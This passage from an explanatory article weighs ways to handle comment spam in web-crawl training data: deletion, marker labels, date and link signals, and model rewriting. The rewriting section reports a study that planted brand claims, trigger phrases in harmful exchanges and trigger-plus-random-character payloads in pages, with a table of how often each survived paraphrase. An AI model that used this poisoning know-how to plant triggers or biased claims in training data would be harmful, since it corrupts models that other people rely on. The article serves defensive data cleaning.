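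A better tool for this purpose would judge each comment as a whole, using the article and the commenter's name and website, with instructions to delete the entire comment if its main purpose is promotion. Even a good tool would leave some spam. Suppose a collection has 300 spam comments and 700 genuine ones, and the tool catches 80% of the spam but wrongly deletes 5% of the genuine ones. It would delete 35 genuine comments and leave 60 spam comments among the remaining 725, or about 8%.

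### Labeling comments

A developer could keep the comments and put a marker in front of them, such as a special token or the line "Reader comments", to replace the cue that extraction often destroys. The model would then learn that flattery and links tend to follow the marker. Ordinary conversations don't contain the marker, so the model should be less likely to produce flattery and links there.

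The marker would also add only a few tokens per page. A developer who uses Trafilatura could insert it where the software joins the comments to the article.

The best evidence for labels comes from a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, which measured how many facts a model can store. The researchers trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthday, an employer and other details. When each fact appeared 100 times, a model stored about one bit of information per parameter. They then mixed in junk text, so that one training token in eight came from the useful biographies.

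The junk reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. A model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits instead of about 100 million. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the capacity fell by only a factor of 2, which would leave about 50 million bits. The model learned from the training text alone that facts after the token were worth storing.

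The researchers compare the token to a site's name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each page. Some evidence from more realistic training supports this. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues in which giving a model information about each page's source improved its performance.

These results are encouraging, but comment spam differs from the junk in the experiment in several ways:

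- **Amount.** Junk made up seven-eighths of the training text, while comment spam probably makes up less than 1%. The loss of knowledge from comment spam should be far smaller, and so should the benefit of labels.
- **Repetition.** The damage depended on how often the useful facts appeared. With 1,000 appearances instead of 100, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to 1.3, even without a marker.
- **Position.** The useful and junk texts were separate. A site's name at the top of a blog post would apply to both the bread recipe and the spam below it, so it couldn't help a model distinguish them. Comments need a marker of their own.
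- **Outcome.** The experiment measured stored facts. A label that protects knowledge may or may not prevent flattery.

Labeling also depends on finding the comments. If the extractor recognizes 80% of threads, the other 20% will be unlabeled, and the model will learn from them as it does now.

The test proposed earlier for base models could show whether labels work. Researchers would train one model with markers and one without, then count the spam each writes after the marker, after an unmarked article, and in plain dialogue. If labels work, the model trained with markers should write less spam in the last two contexts.

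### Labels that web pages already contain

Giving every comment the same marker doesn't distinguish a thoughtful correction from a casino advertisement. The HTML often contains information that could separate them, if the developer reads it before the extractor discards it.

The `nofollow` attribute can identify a link that the site's owner probably didn't write. It can't identify spam by itself, because a genuine reader's link to their own blog gets the same attribute. Many old blogs never used it, and a comment without a link won't have it. It would be most useful for empty praise from a commenter whose name links to a shop, because text extraction discards that link and leaves only the praise.

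Dates may be more informative. Spam keeps arriving long after readers have lost interest, so a comment posted six years after the article deserves more suspicion than one posted the same day. Suppose a set of old posts has 70 comments from the first year, of which 7 are spam, and 30 later comments, of which 27 are spam. Deleting everything after the first year would remove 27 of the 34 spam comments and only 3 of the 66 genuine ones. A developer would need a labeled sample to choose the cutoff. Some late comments are especially valuable, such as a note that a link no longer works or that a medicine is no longer on sale.

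Graf and colleagues make related suggestions, also untested. A developer could filter comments by age, give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, or compare snapshots of a page and flag it when new comments appear. For old spam, the comparison could reveal threads that are still growing under articles nobody has edited in years, which is a stronger clue than whether the comment form is still open.

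Developers can use all of these signals to decide which comments to delete as well as which to label. A developer might delete late comments with links and keep the rest, preceded by a marker.

### Rewriting pages with a model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives the rewriting. They added one of four kinds of text to pages that had passed all the quality filters, split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

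| Planted text | Pages | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| A trigger phrase in a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger phrase | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all of the text that depended on exact wording or strange characters, but about two-thirds of the brand claims survived. This is expected, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. Similarly, the trigger phrase in the harmful exchanges rarely survived, but their content did on 70.0% of the pages.

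The brand claims resemble the fluent comments that spammers now write with language models, so rewriting would probably keep many of those comments too. Graf and colleagues didn't test empty praise such as "Great post!", which a model writing like an encyclopedia might drop or turn into a sentence about the article's popularity.

Rewriting could also make the surviving spam harder to recognize. If the model turned the end of example A into "Garden furniture is available from patio-chairs.example", the greeting, the flattery and the first person would be gone, and the sentence would read like part of the article. The planted claims were written in a distinctive question-and-answer layout, which rewriting often removed. Only 34.3% of the pages kept both the claim and that layout, so the layout was lost on almost half of the pages where the claim survived. A filter that runs after rewriting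 would therefore have fewer clues.

Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about six to train on one. If one model rewrites every page and another of the same size trains on the result, the rewriting takes about two-thirds as many operations as the training. The rewriting model can also introduce errors into good articles. Comment spam alone wouldn't justify rewriting, but developers who already rewrite pages for other reasons should remove the spam first.

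### Which option to choose

Storing articles and comments separately during extraction may be the most useful step. Developers could then try several treatments without processing the crawl again, and could run the training experiment described earlier on the same data. For a general English crawl, deleting the comments under articles and keeping forums is the safest choice for now, because it removes the most spam while losing little text. Labeling could be better because it keeps genuine discussions, but it needs testing first.

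| Situation | Suggested treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| There is more text than the developer needs | Delete comments under articles and keep forums | Losing corrections and useful answers |
| Text is scarce, as in less common languages | Judge each comment alongside its article | Keeping fluent spam and deleting genuine comments on sensitive subjects |
| Genuine discussion is valuable and the HTML is available | Label comments, and delete late ones with links | Missing threads that the extractor doesn't recognize |
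| Only the extracted text is available | Clean line by line, and check a sample by hand | Keeping friendly spam that reads well on its own |
| The developer already rewrites pages | Remove spam before rewriting | Turning advertisements into neutral prose |
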